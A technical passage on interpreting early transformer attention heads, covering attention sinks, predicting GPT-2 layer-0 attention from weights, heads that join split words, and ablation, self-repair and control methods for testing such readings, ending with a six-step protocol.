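The softmax function makes the weights depend on one another. Suppose the exponentials of the scores for a and b are 3 and 1, so the head gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If we add another token with an exponential of 4, it gets a weight of 0.5, and the first two weights fall to 0.375 and 0.125. Tokens a and b then each contribute half as much as before, even though nothing about them has changed.

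In general, if the new token takes a share w of the attention and the other scores stay the same, then

new write = (1 − w) × old write + w × o_new

When the head attends to a new token, the write moves in a straight line from its old value towards that token's output. The contributions from the old sources all shrink by the same factor.

Tokens also face more competition for attention in longer texts. Against 1,000 other tokens with equal scores, a token needs a score about 6.9 higher to get half the attention, because e^6.9 is about 1,000. A head that attends mostly to one token in a short sentence may therefore write an average over many tokens in a long document.

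### Attention sinks

If o_new is zero in the equation above, the new token adds nothing to the write but still multiplies the rest of it by 1 − w, so the head writes almost nothing when w is close to one.

Many heads attend by default to one token, called an attention sink. It is often the special token that marks the start of the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when little or nothing in the text is useful to the head, so the surplus goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero.

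In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the text they plotted, the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream very little by default and a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe.

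A small output at the sink is close to a mathematical requirement for switching a head off this way. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound for a head that gives at least 1 − ε of its attention to one position and whose whole write has length at most δ. If V is the length of the longest output from any source, then

‖o_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

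The sink's output can be at most 0.22V when the sink receives 90% of the attention and the write is no longer than a tenth of V.

A head could also write zero without a sink, as in the last row of the table above, where two outputs cancelled. This is possible whenever zero lies inside the region that the outputs enclose. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) considers this option and another, in which a token attends to itself and has a zero value. It gives geometric conditions under which neither can occur in an optimal transformer, because later tokens may need the values that would have to cancel or vanish. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a task in which a head must act at a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. To make the error vanish, a one-layer softmax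 model has to put nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every non-trigger position. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights need not sum to one, and a model can solve the task without a sink.

These proofs cover idealised models, but experiments on trained models also suggest that a sink can serve mainly to keep attention away from other tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) redistributed a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens. At the layers tested, this did more damage than setting the head's entire output to zero. Fesser and colleagues found the same asymmetry in image models. For sinks with very small values, setting the value to zero changed the final representations little, but removing the attention to the sink changed them much more, because softmax then gave that attention to other positions.

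It is less clear how common sinks are in the first few layers. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* holds that every head needs one. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) finds that the earliest layers of LLaMa2 13B apparently work without them. In that model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector at the start token, and later heads use it to send their surplus attention there. A layer-0 head cannot use such a vector because no layer has written anything yet, so any sink it has, like the apostrophe head's, must come from the embeddings.

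*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from three models and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Removing heads with high average attention to the start token, a sink, consistently had minimal effect on the score. This is good evidence that such heads do little on most text. It is weak evidence that they have no function, because a head that acts only after apostrophes would also have a high average, and an exam of this kind might hardly test it.

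### When the sink has an output of its own

If the sink's output is sizeable, the head writes a particular vector even when no token matches its target. Suppose a head writes (4, 0) when it attends fully to its target and (0, −3) when it attends fully to the sink. An MLP neuron that responds to negative values of the second coordinate would then detect attention to the sink, and so the lack of a match. With half the attention on each, the head writes (2, −1.5), so the second coordinate also shows how much attention went to the sink.

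Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in the same image model. In one group of heads, the sink's value was less than a fifth as long as a typical value. In the other group, it had a normal length, and each head added nearly the same vector at every position. Zeroing the values in the second group changed the final representations substantially. Swapping in a sink value from another image had a much smaller effect, so the shared vector depended little on the image.

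For a layer-0 head whose only sink is the start token, the distinction between a silent sink and one with a message is partly a matter of bookkeeping. The start token is the same in every text, so its output o_s is a fixed vector. If the head gives the sink a share w and its target the rest, its write is

w o_s + (1 − w) o_target = o_s + (1 − w)(o_target − o_s)

The first term is a constant, which the layer's output bias could cancel. Some software moves value biases out of the heads, which can give a large output to a sink that had almost none, because the sink token's own contribution had been cancelling the bias. The difference o_target − o_s is the same under either convention, so it is safer to interpret.

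Sinks at other positions can carry more information, since there can be several of them and they depend on the text. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) studied a head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium that had two sinks on the same prompt. Later tokens fell into two clusters according to the sink they attended to, and the same clusters were visible in the residual stream at layer 17. This shows that the head's write marks tokens by sink, but not that layer 17 uses the grouping.

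They also construct a model that uses such a mark to average the numbers that come after a separator token. Every number x starts as the vector (x, −1), and the separator as (0, −s) with s very large. In the first layer, the tokens after the separator attend almost entirely to it, so it acts as a sink, and the head writes (0, s) to each of them. This gives them a huge second coordinate, which earlier numbers lack, and so marks them as coming after the separator. The separator attends to itself, so its own second coordinate cancels to zero. A second head then attends only to tokens with a large second coordinate and averages their first coordinates.

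Zhang and colleagues suggest that sinks at the first token mainly switch heads off, while sinks at later tokens mark segments of the text. A newline can also serve as a sink, as in the character-counting heads described in a later section. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of media, argues that even small sink values can act as a shared bias across all tokens. Rotating head outputs towards the sink's value, without changing their length, consistently improved performance.

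### Whether position reaches the write

In GPT-2, W_OV acts on position embeddings as well as token embeddings, so two copies of the same token at positions j and k produce different outputs. Apart from the normalisation scale, the difference is W_OV (p_j − p_k), so a head can copy information about the source token's position as well as its identity. Comparing the size of the vectors W_OV p_j with that of W_OV e_t shows how much a particular head does this.

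Rotary embeddings act only on queries and keys, so in layer 0 of a rotary model, o_j depends on the token alone. Position can still affect the write through the attention weights. If a head attends evenly to all n tokens so far, the start token's share is 1/n, so its contribution to the write shrinks as the text goes on, and a later layer could use it to estimate n. A later section covers heads whose attention falls off regularly with distance. From layer 1 on, the values can also carry position, because layer 0 may have written it into the stream.

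When a text consists of one token repeated many times, the output-value weights of a layer-0 head in a rotary model produce the same vector at every position. Any weighted average of these vectors is that same vector, so the head writes the same thing at every position, whatever its attention pattern. In GPT-2, by contrast, the vectors still differ because the model adds a different position embedding at each position.

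*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) used repeated tokens to study attention. It proves that in a rotary model with bounded queries and keys, the first token's share of attention goes to zero as the repetition gets longer. GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, still gave its first token a lot of attention. When the researchers swapped the first position embedding with that of another position t, this attention sink moved to position t, so it depends on the position embedding and not on the token that comes first.

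### Predicting the targets from first-layer weights

So far, the attention weights have been given. In layer 0, researchers can also work out much about them in advance, because the inputs to the scores are as simple as the inputs to the values. Kamoda and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small. They put e + p, divided by its scale σ, in place of the stream vectors on both sides of the score and expanded the product. Write e_i for the embedding of the token at position i, and b for W_Kᵀ times the head's query bias. The score that position i gives to position j, before division by the square root of the head dimension, is then

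s_ij = (e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (bᵀe_j + bᵀp_j) / σ_j

The expression omits any part of the score that is the same for every j, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. The key bias adds only such a constant, so it has no effect. The last two terms don't depend on the current token's embedding or position, so they raise or lower the scores of particular source tokens and positions by fixed amounts.

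| Term | Compares or favours | Main finding in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| e_iᵀ W_QK e_j | Current token with source token | Some heads favour the first part of a word or name, others an identical token |
| p_iᵀ W_QK p_j | Current position with source position | Wavy, with high scores for near positions |
| p_iᵀ W_QK e_j | Current position with source token | Small effect |
| e_iᵀ W_QK p_j | Current token with source position | Small effect |
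| bᵀe_j | Certain source tokens | Favours rare tokens in several heads |
| bᵀp_j | Certain source positions | Rises steadily with position, which favours recent tokens |

Kamoda and colleagues measured how much each term matters by subtracting it from the scores, recomputing the attention and comparing the result with the original pattern. The two terms that combine tokens and positions mattered less than the other four.

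The token-to-token term shows which earlier tokens a head would attend to if position had no effect. Kamoda and colleagues computed this term for "iens", the second half of "sapiens", against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The token " sap" ranked first in heads 4 and 7, and "Al", as in "Aliens", ranked second in head 7. For "tarian", "Liber" ranked first in head 4. The term also captured names and phrases in head 7, where "Michael" and "Peter" scored high for "Jackson", and "aluminum", "copper" and "sodium" scored high for "chloride".

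They tested every head on pairs of adjacent tokens in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. For each current token, they measured how well the token-to-token term separates the tokens that often come just before it from the rest of the vocabulary, using AUROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The average over all current tokens was 0.88 for head 7, 0.81 for head 11 and 0.79 for head 6. Head 5 scored only 0.29, so it tends to favour tokens that rarely come just before the current one. The test counts every frequent pair, including names and ordinary phrases, so a high score shows that a head favours common neighbours in general, not just pieces of the same split word.

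Matching tokens could be anywhere in the text, so the position terms matter too. The steady rise and the wave together put most of the attention on the nearest tokens, even before token identity is considered. Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with real attention at position 500 of OpenWebText texts. The prediction was close for head 7 but failed for head 1, which mostly attends to the current token, because that head's token-to-token term strongly favours identical tokens and outweighs the position terms. The full set of six terms does explain head 1's attention.

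The scales σ do not cancel, and the large σ at the first position causes the extra attention described earlier. The first token can therefore act as an attention sink. In a long text, however, the scores of nearby tokens can exceed the first token's score, and in some heads the extra attention to it then largely disappears.

The same scale affects the values. The first token's output is W_OV (e + p) divided by a large σ, so the token's own part shrinks. To the extent that p dominates the sum, the output is nearly the same whatever the first token is, as a sink requires. Kamoda and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in GPT-2 medium that found the first token's value vector was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

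This method depends on features of GPT-2 that many newer models lack. Llama 3 has no query bias, so the last two terms vanish, and it uses rotary embeddings, so it has no position vectors to multiply out. The analysis also doesn't explain how attention to a nearby piece turns off when the current word is a single token and needs no joining. Kamoda and colleagues leave that question to future work.

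### What heads write when a word is split

The six terms explain where GPT-2's first heads attend, but not what those heads write after attending from "iens" to " sap", because none of the terms contains W_OV. Most of what researchers know about the write comes from experiments on larger models.

Detokenization combines the pieces of a word into one representation. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured attention in Llama2-7B on 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second piece attended strongly to the first, more strongly than single-token words attended to the token before them. In later layers, this attention fell by up to about 90%. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) also finds heads in the lowest layers that pass information from earlier to later pieces of a word. These heads are among the most important in their layers for the later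 pieces but unimportant for other tokens.

Busigin and Pinter (2026) isolated the write in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took English words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token and split them in two. They then measured how closely the model's vector at the second piece, near the end of the network, matched its vector for the whole word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" + "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" + "or".

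Both splits end in "or", so any difference between the runs at that position must come through attention. Busigin and Pinter ran the failed split but replaced the attention output of layer 1, the second layer, with the output from the successful split. The final vector moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, the replacement closed 53% of the gap on average, more than replacing any other single component. On a slightly different measure, it closed 51% for split words but only 6% between ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat".

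Three heads account for most of the effect, and almost all of it comes through the value vectors at the first piece. Replacing queries, keys or attention patterns made a negligible difference. When two words share their first piece but not their second, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", the strongest of these heads writes almost the same vector in both, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. When the first pieces differ, the similarity falls to 0.144. The direction of this head's write therefore depends almost entirely on the token attended to rather than the token that receives it.

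The write's average cosine similarity to the embedding of the whole word is 0.053 for the three heads, compared with −0.01 for the others. Two random directions in Llama2-7B's 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the alignment is real but slight. Someone comparing these heads' outputs with the vocabulary might therefore miss their function. It would be more natural to compare the outputs with the input weights of the following MLP layer, because that layer combines the write with the second piece. Setting the output of the layer-1 MLP to zero at the second piece lowered the match with the whole word from 0.95 to 0.78.

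Kaplan and colleagues described the MLP's part as looking a word up in an internal lexicon. They removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word in words split into pieces, such as "eating" ("eat" and "ing"). The share of words they could still identify from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect. Busigin and Pinter agree that the MLP layers combine the pieces, but dispute that this works like a lookup. When they gradually scaled up the MLP's output, the match with the whole word improved smoothly, without the jump they would expect from a discrete entry.

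The process happens at different depths in different models. In the six rotary models that Busigin and Pinter tested, the stream at the second piece contained most of what the model needs within the first few layers. The five models with learned position embeddings took longer. Replacing the whole stream at the second piece after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap in GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, compared with 60.5% in Llama2-7B. The two GPT-2 models did not reach 80% until layer 7. If GPT-2 small behaves like the larger GPT-2 models, head 7 in its layer 0 may attend to the right piece long before the model has assembled the word. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a rotary head can attend precisely to the previous token and that learned position embeddings make this harder.

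Their method needs a whole-word vector for comparison, so it cannot cover words that the model always receives in pieces. Kaplan and colleagues studied such words by inserting the vector from the last piece into a new prompt and asking Llama2-7B to repeat the word. For 77% of the words, the model produced all the original pieces when given the vector from at least one layer. This shows that the vector at the last piece often comes to represent the whole word, but it does not show that the same kind of write in layer 1 is responsible.

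## Testing a reading against activations and ablations

Busigin and Pinter identified the heads that join split words by swapping those heads' outputs between runs. Other readings need similar tests, starting with a comparison against recorded activations.

### Comparing the predicted write with the recorded one

The simplest test compares the vector predicted from the weights with the vector that the head adds when the model processes text. If we put the recorded attention weights and stream vectors into the head equation, the result matches the recorded write for any head, apart from rounding, so the match only checks the code. The comparison tests the reading when the prediction uses something simpler, such as token embeddings in place of the stream in layer 1, a rule for where the head attends, or two output directions in place of all 64.

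Cosine similarity measures whether the two vectors point the same way. Variance explained also takes their length into account:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖write − prediction‖² / Σ ‖write − average write‖²

Cosine similarity and explained variance can give very different results. Suppose a head writes (10, 1) at half the positions and (10, −1) at the other half. A prediction of (10, 0) everywhere has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with every write, but it explains none of the variance because it misses the only part that changes. The writes of early heads can have a large constant part, so it is safer to subtract the average write before taking cosines.

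Variance explained (R²) depends mostly on the positions where the write is large. The Gemma 7B head described earlier writes strongly only after an apostrophe, so its R² would mostly reflect those positions. An average of cosines would mostly reflect the head's default attention to the start token. Reporting both scores separately for each attention target avoids this problem.

In very small models, one can check a reading on every possible input. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* trained models on random walks over a grid, with one token for each step left, right, up or down. Because the first-layer head averages a vector for each step, its write should contain the walker's position divided by the number of steps. After right, right and up, that is (2/3, 1/3). A linear probe recovers both coordinates from the stream just after the attention layer.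 The model's input has at most eight steps, so there are only 65,536 full-length sequences to check.

For a language model, the best substitute is a large sample of ordinary text, because prompts chosen to show a behaviour can suggest the wrong label. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, researchers distinguished "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, from "backup" heads, which seemed to do so only after the name movers were removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) notes that on more general text, backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model too.

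Recorded attention can also show that a head hardly uses a function present in its weights. A small character-level model trained on Nietzsche's writings has six layers of four heads, and one head in the last layer stands out as a copying head. The real parts of its eigenvalues add up to 0.615 of their total magnitude, while no other head exceeds about 0.35. Its token-to-token table also looks like a rule for brackets, because attending to an opening bracket raises the score of a closing one and attending to a closing bracket lowers the score of an opening one.

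The output-value weights contain half of a bracket-closing mechanism. To close brackets correctly, the head would also need to attend to opening brackets that still lack a partner. On a few hand-written sentences, it attended to the most recent bracket instead. In "A (B (C) D", it gave more attention to the inner opening bracket, which already has a partner, than to the outer one. Otherwise it mostly attended to whatever came after an earlier copy of the current character. A few sentences can't establish what the head does in general, but they count against the claim that it tracks nesting.

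### Splitting a change in the write

When an edit to the text changes a head's write, the head may have attended elsewhere, the sources may have supplied different vectors, or both. Let A_j and o_j be the attention weight and output for source j before the edit, and ΔA_j and Δo_j the changes. Then

Δwrite = Σ_j ΔA_j o_j + Σ_j A_j Δo_j + Σ_j ΔA_j Δo_j

The three sums are the attention effect, the value effect and their interaction. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens whose outputs along some direction are 4 and 0, so it writes 3. After an edit, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the first token's output has risen to 8. The head now writes 2.

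| Part of the change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 | −2 |
| Value | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 | +3 |
| Interaction | −0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 | −2 |
| Total | | −1 |

With the old attention pattern, the write would have risen to 6, so a researcher who looked only at values would have got the sign of the change wrong. Multiplying each change by the average of the other quantity before and after avoids a separate interaction term. Here, this gives −3 for attention and +2 for values. The two still sum to the exact total change, but the split no longer shows that the changes affected each other.

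The formula is simpler for a head in layer 0. If we replace one token, Δo_j is zero for every other token, because no earlier layer could have carried the change to them. Their contributions can therefore change only through attention. From layer 1 on, a single replacement can change the outputs of every later token.

If the edit adds tokens, they contribute their own term, the sum of each one's attention weight times its output. Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ICL-R*, use this version to describe the effect of putting worked examples before a question in the input to a model that handles images and text. The examples change where the question's tokens attend and what those tokens supply, and they also contribute information directly.

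The interaction can be large enough to matter. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) changed the keys and values of 256 spans of text, separately and together. The separate effects did not add up to the joint one, and the predictions of a predictor with an interaction term had a correlation of 0.98 with the difference. The relative importance of attention and values also varies between models. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) found that updating the attention term predicted the response on a binding task better than updating the value term did in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, while the reverse was true in Llama 3.2, mainly for one of two prompt layouts.

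Researchers can also test the role of attention by changing the attention pattern. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaced heads' attention patterns with equal weights on all tokens so far and left the values unchanged. This removes any effect that depends on selecting particular tokens. If a head already spreads its attention evenly, the edit does almost nothing, even when the model relies heavily on the head, so a null result doesn't mean that the head is unimportant.

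### Replacing the whole write

Zero ablation replaces the head's write with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average write over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's write on another text drawn at random. These methods give different results because they differ in how they treat the head's average write, c, and the part that varies with the text x, v(x).

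| Method | What the head now writes | Average squared size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | ‖c‖² + average of ‖v‖² |
| Mean | c | average of ‖v‖² |
| Resample | c + v(x′), where x′ is the other text | 2 × average of ‖v‖² |

The constant c carries no information about the text, but later layers were trained with c always present, so it acts like a bias that their weights are adapted to. When c belongs to a layer-0 head, removing it shifts the input of every later layer. A head can therefore look essential under zero ablation even if the model doesn't use anything the head reads.

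The result of zero ablation also depends on whether the value biases count as part of the head, as noted earlier for TransformerLens. Mean and resample ablation give the same result either way.

In GPT-2, the average write of an early head may differ between positions, especially at the start of the text. If so, replacing every write with a single overall average removes information about position as well as tokens. Replacing each write with the average for its position removes the information about tokens but keeps the information about position.

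*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) similarly explains why zero ablation is harsh. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs outside their normal range. The paper reduced a model to the components needed for a task, and had to keep more components when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced the rest with averages.

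*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied. Spoofing happens when the replacement gives later layers information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the stream. For example, if we resample an early head that writes the identity of the previous token, later layers receive the identity of some other token. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant vector that they find does the least damage.

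Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing. They also ranked components by counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a closely matched prompt with different names. The correlation with this ranking was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

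An ablation can even strengthen the signal it was meant to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement on one scale. Let a be a component's activation on one prompt, a′ its activation on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and m their midpoint. Replacing a with the value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the opposite prompt's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so m is 4. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which overshoots the value for "false". Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which exaggerates the existing signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair.

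### Removing one direction or one connection

A whole-head ablation can't confirm a reading of one particular direction, because it removes everything else the head writes too. If u is a unit vector in the direction of interest and k is the average of u·write, we can replace just that part:

new write = write − (u·write − k) u

If the head marks plural nouns along u, this edit should change how the model handles plurals and little else. It can still affect other features, since feature directions may overlap.

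To test a single connection, we leave the write in the stream but subtract it from the input of one later neuron or head. For an MLP neuron with input weights w, holding the normalisation scale σ fixed, the subtraction changes the neuron's pre-activation by −w·write/σ. We can calculate that change from the weights and the recorded write, but we need the experiment to see whether the neuron's activation changes and whether that affects the model's output. For a later attention head, we can subtract the write from the input to the queries, keys or values separately.

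In these tests, we must also choose whether to freeze later attention patterns at their original values. If we do, the edit can act only through later values and MLP layers. If we don't, it can also change where later heads attend. The difference between the two results shows how much of the effect depends on later attention changing. An early head that mainly changes where later heads attend would look useless if every pattern were frozen.

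Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, used a test of this kind to show that later heads can erase an early write. They studied GELU-4L, a model with four layers, and measured how much of a vector b is present in another vector a by the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

On 300 samples of training text, they took b to be the write of L0H2, a head in the first layer, and a to be the residual stream at later points. The ratio was about 1 right after the head wrote and stayed there through layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after layer 2's attention heads wrote. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together cancelled about 91% of its write in the median case.

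The layer-2 heads could have been writing in that direction regardless of what L0H2 did. To test this, Janiak and colleagues removed L0H2's write from only the value inputs of those six heads. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the layer-2 heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

An erased write may still be useful, since in GELU-4L the MLP of layer 0 and all of layer 1 can read it before it is erased. But erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading, because this method multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix as if no later layer changed it. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the method indicated that L0H2 raised the score of "bottom" above that of "top". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text left this result unchanged, so the effect could not have come from reading the prompt. The head's contribution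 to the difference between the two scores is close to constant, so I expect zero and mean ablation to give quite different results.

GELU-4L is one small model, but later work found a similar pattern in a deeper one. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a twelve-layer model with GPT-2 small's architecture and inserted new writes at different depths. A write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time the model computed its output scores, while one made in the last third kept up to eight tenths. Oskin found that the bottom two layers erase the input token and store its information along other directions. An early head's effect is therefore easier to measure in the next layer or two than at the output.

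### When other components compensate

A small effect after ablation can also mean that other components have compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the competing one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main name movers changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group alone.

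Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct next token if no later component responds. They define

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token.

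Part of the compensation for an ablated head comes from normalisation. Removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number (its scale) and amplifies everything that remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Freezing the scale during the ablation removes this effect.

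Self-repair can also occur because a later component stops opposing the removed head. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair on indirect object identification to two heads that normally lower the predicted name's score.

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues now argue that this kind of opposition is the single explanation. On true-or-false questions in four models, they varied the dose given to the one or two neurons that mattered most and measured the response of 81 later directions. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a mechanism that turned on only after damage. Of these, 52 worked against the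 main neurons and 16 reinforced them. In GPT-2 small's name-moving circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also responded in proportion to the dose, all in the opposing direction.

Gong and colleagues instead describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. The two accounts are similar, because a head that supports the answer and opposes the main heads by equal amounts has no net effect in the intact model and so looks dormant. The proportional law is more specific, but its main evidence comes from one task and from directions chosen because they favour or suppress words about truth and falsity.

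Gong and colleagues find backup heads by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already removed, and ranking the candidates by how much larger the effect is the second time. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665.

It is unclear how much self-repair affects ablations of early heads. Rushing and Nanda found it mostly in later layers, but they measured only direct effects on output scores, which may be a small part of what an early head does. They also note informally that heads attending to the previous token don't seem to be repaired.

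### Controls

Removing almost any part of a model does some harm, so an ablation needs a comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing these components hurt more than removing a random set with the same number of each. But removing the components selected for a different task hurt nearly as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy under one selection method and 5.4 under another. The conclusions also held under mean ablation. A random control can therefore show that a head matters, but showing what it does also requires testing unrelated tasks that its removal should not affect.

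Random heads can also be too easy a comparison if removing them barely affects the model. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal hurt task performance and shifted the model's predictions. When they used these sets in place of the name movers, the AUROC for finding the backups fell to about 0.40, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the method's results.

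If the control for a single direction is a random direction in the stream, removing it from the head's write will usually change almost nothing, because it lies mostly outside the space the head can write to. A fairer control lies inside the head's 64-dimensional output space and carries as much variance as the direction under test.

A pattern in a head's writes may come from the embeddings rather than from anything the head has learned, because even a random matrix tends to send similar embeddings to similar outputs. If the writes for plural nouns form a cluster, for example, that cluster may already exist in the embedding table. Replacing W_OV with a random matrix of the same rank and singular values, while keeping the trained embeddings, shows how much of the pattern remains without the learned directions.

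### Five descriptions and four tests

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried to set a standard for a complete account of a model. The paper mainly studied a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters and four heads per layer. The model reads sequences of three kinds of bracket and outputs, at each position, the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the sequence has been valid so far.

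McCann described every component in five ways:

- the sizes and directions of its weights
- features from sparse autoencoders and similar trained dictionaries
- the effects of interventions
- the regions of input space in which the MLP layers act as linear maps
- an explicit specification of the algorithm

The weights suggested that L0H2 counts bracket depth. Its query-key matrix is small, so it attends almost evenly, and its output-value matrix is large. It writes the average of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one, and the next MLP layer uses the position to turn this average back into a count. Ablation supported this reading, since removing L0H2 increased the loss more than removing any other head. Large weights did not always mean that a head mattered, however. Two heads in the second layer had output-value matrices about as large as those of active heads, but removing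 either changed the loss by less than 0.0001.

The descriptions did not all agree at first. A hand-written specification put the depth counter in a different head, and used three heads and 15 neurons where the trained model used many more. To resolve this, McCann replaced the specification with the trained model itself, folding in its normalisation weights and assigning a role to each part. The fifth description then fits by construction, so its agreement with the others is weak evidence.

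The account also had to pass four numerical tests, with thresholds fixed before the analysis. McCann applied them to the main model and to four copies trained from different random starting weights, which shared only its input and output tables.

| Test | Threshold | Main model | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019; three pass |
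| Largest mean squared difference in weights after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation losses | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

Only the output test could have failed for the main model, and it failed narrowly. The weight difference is zero because the specification is the model. The two correlations are high because the prediction method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along the path from the ablated value to the original, so it must reproduce the ablation effect apart from numerical error. McCann acknowledges that these three passes only check that the testing procedure works. The four copies provide a real test of the weights and causal effects, and all of them fail it. For the copies, the two correlations are also the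 same measurement reported twice.

It is better to measure an early head's ablation effect directly than to estimate it with attribution patching, a popular shortcut that uses the gradient at one point. Across five versions of the small model, the correlation between estimated and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. On Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, the correlation was 0.05 over six layers, compared with 0.98 for integrated gradients.

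McCann did not apply the full set of descriptions and tests to Pythia-70m. Apart from the patching comparison, McCann mainly used nine separately trained versions of the model to show that their residual streams match closely only after a rotation, so a direction found in one version can't simply be carried over to another. It remains an open question whether anyone can describe a language model as completely as this bracket model.

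### A protocol for one early head

1. State the reading as a prediction: which tokens the head attends to, which direction it writes for them, and which later neuron or head reads that direction. Decide in advance what result would count against it.
2. Compute the head's output for every vocabulary token, with the normalisation weights folded in. In GPT-2, do the same for every position.
3. Record attention weights and writes on ordinary text. Subtract the average write at each position, then report cosine and variance explained for each attention target, including any sink.
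4. Replace the attended token in some texts and a different token in others. Split each change in the write into attention, value and interaction.
5. Ablate the head with its average for each position and with resampled writes. Run each version with the later normalisation scales both free and frozen.
6. Remove only the predicted direction. Then remove the write only from the input of the predicted reader, with later attention patterns first frozen and then free.
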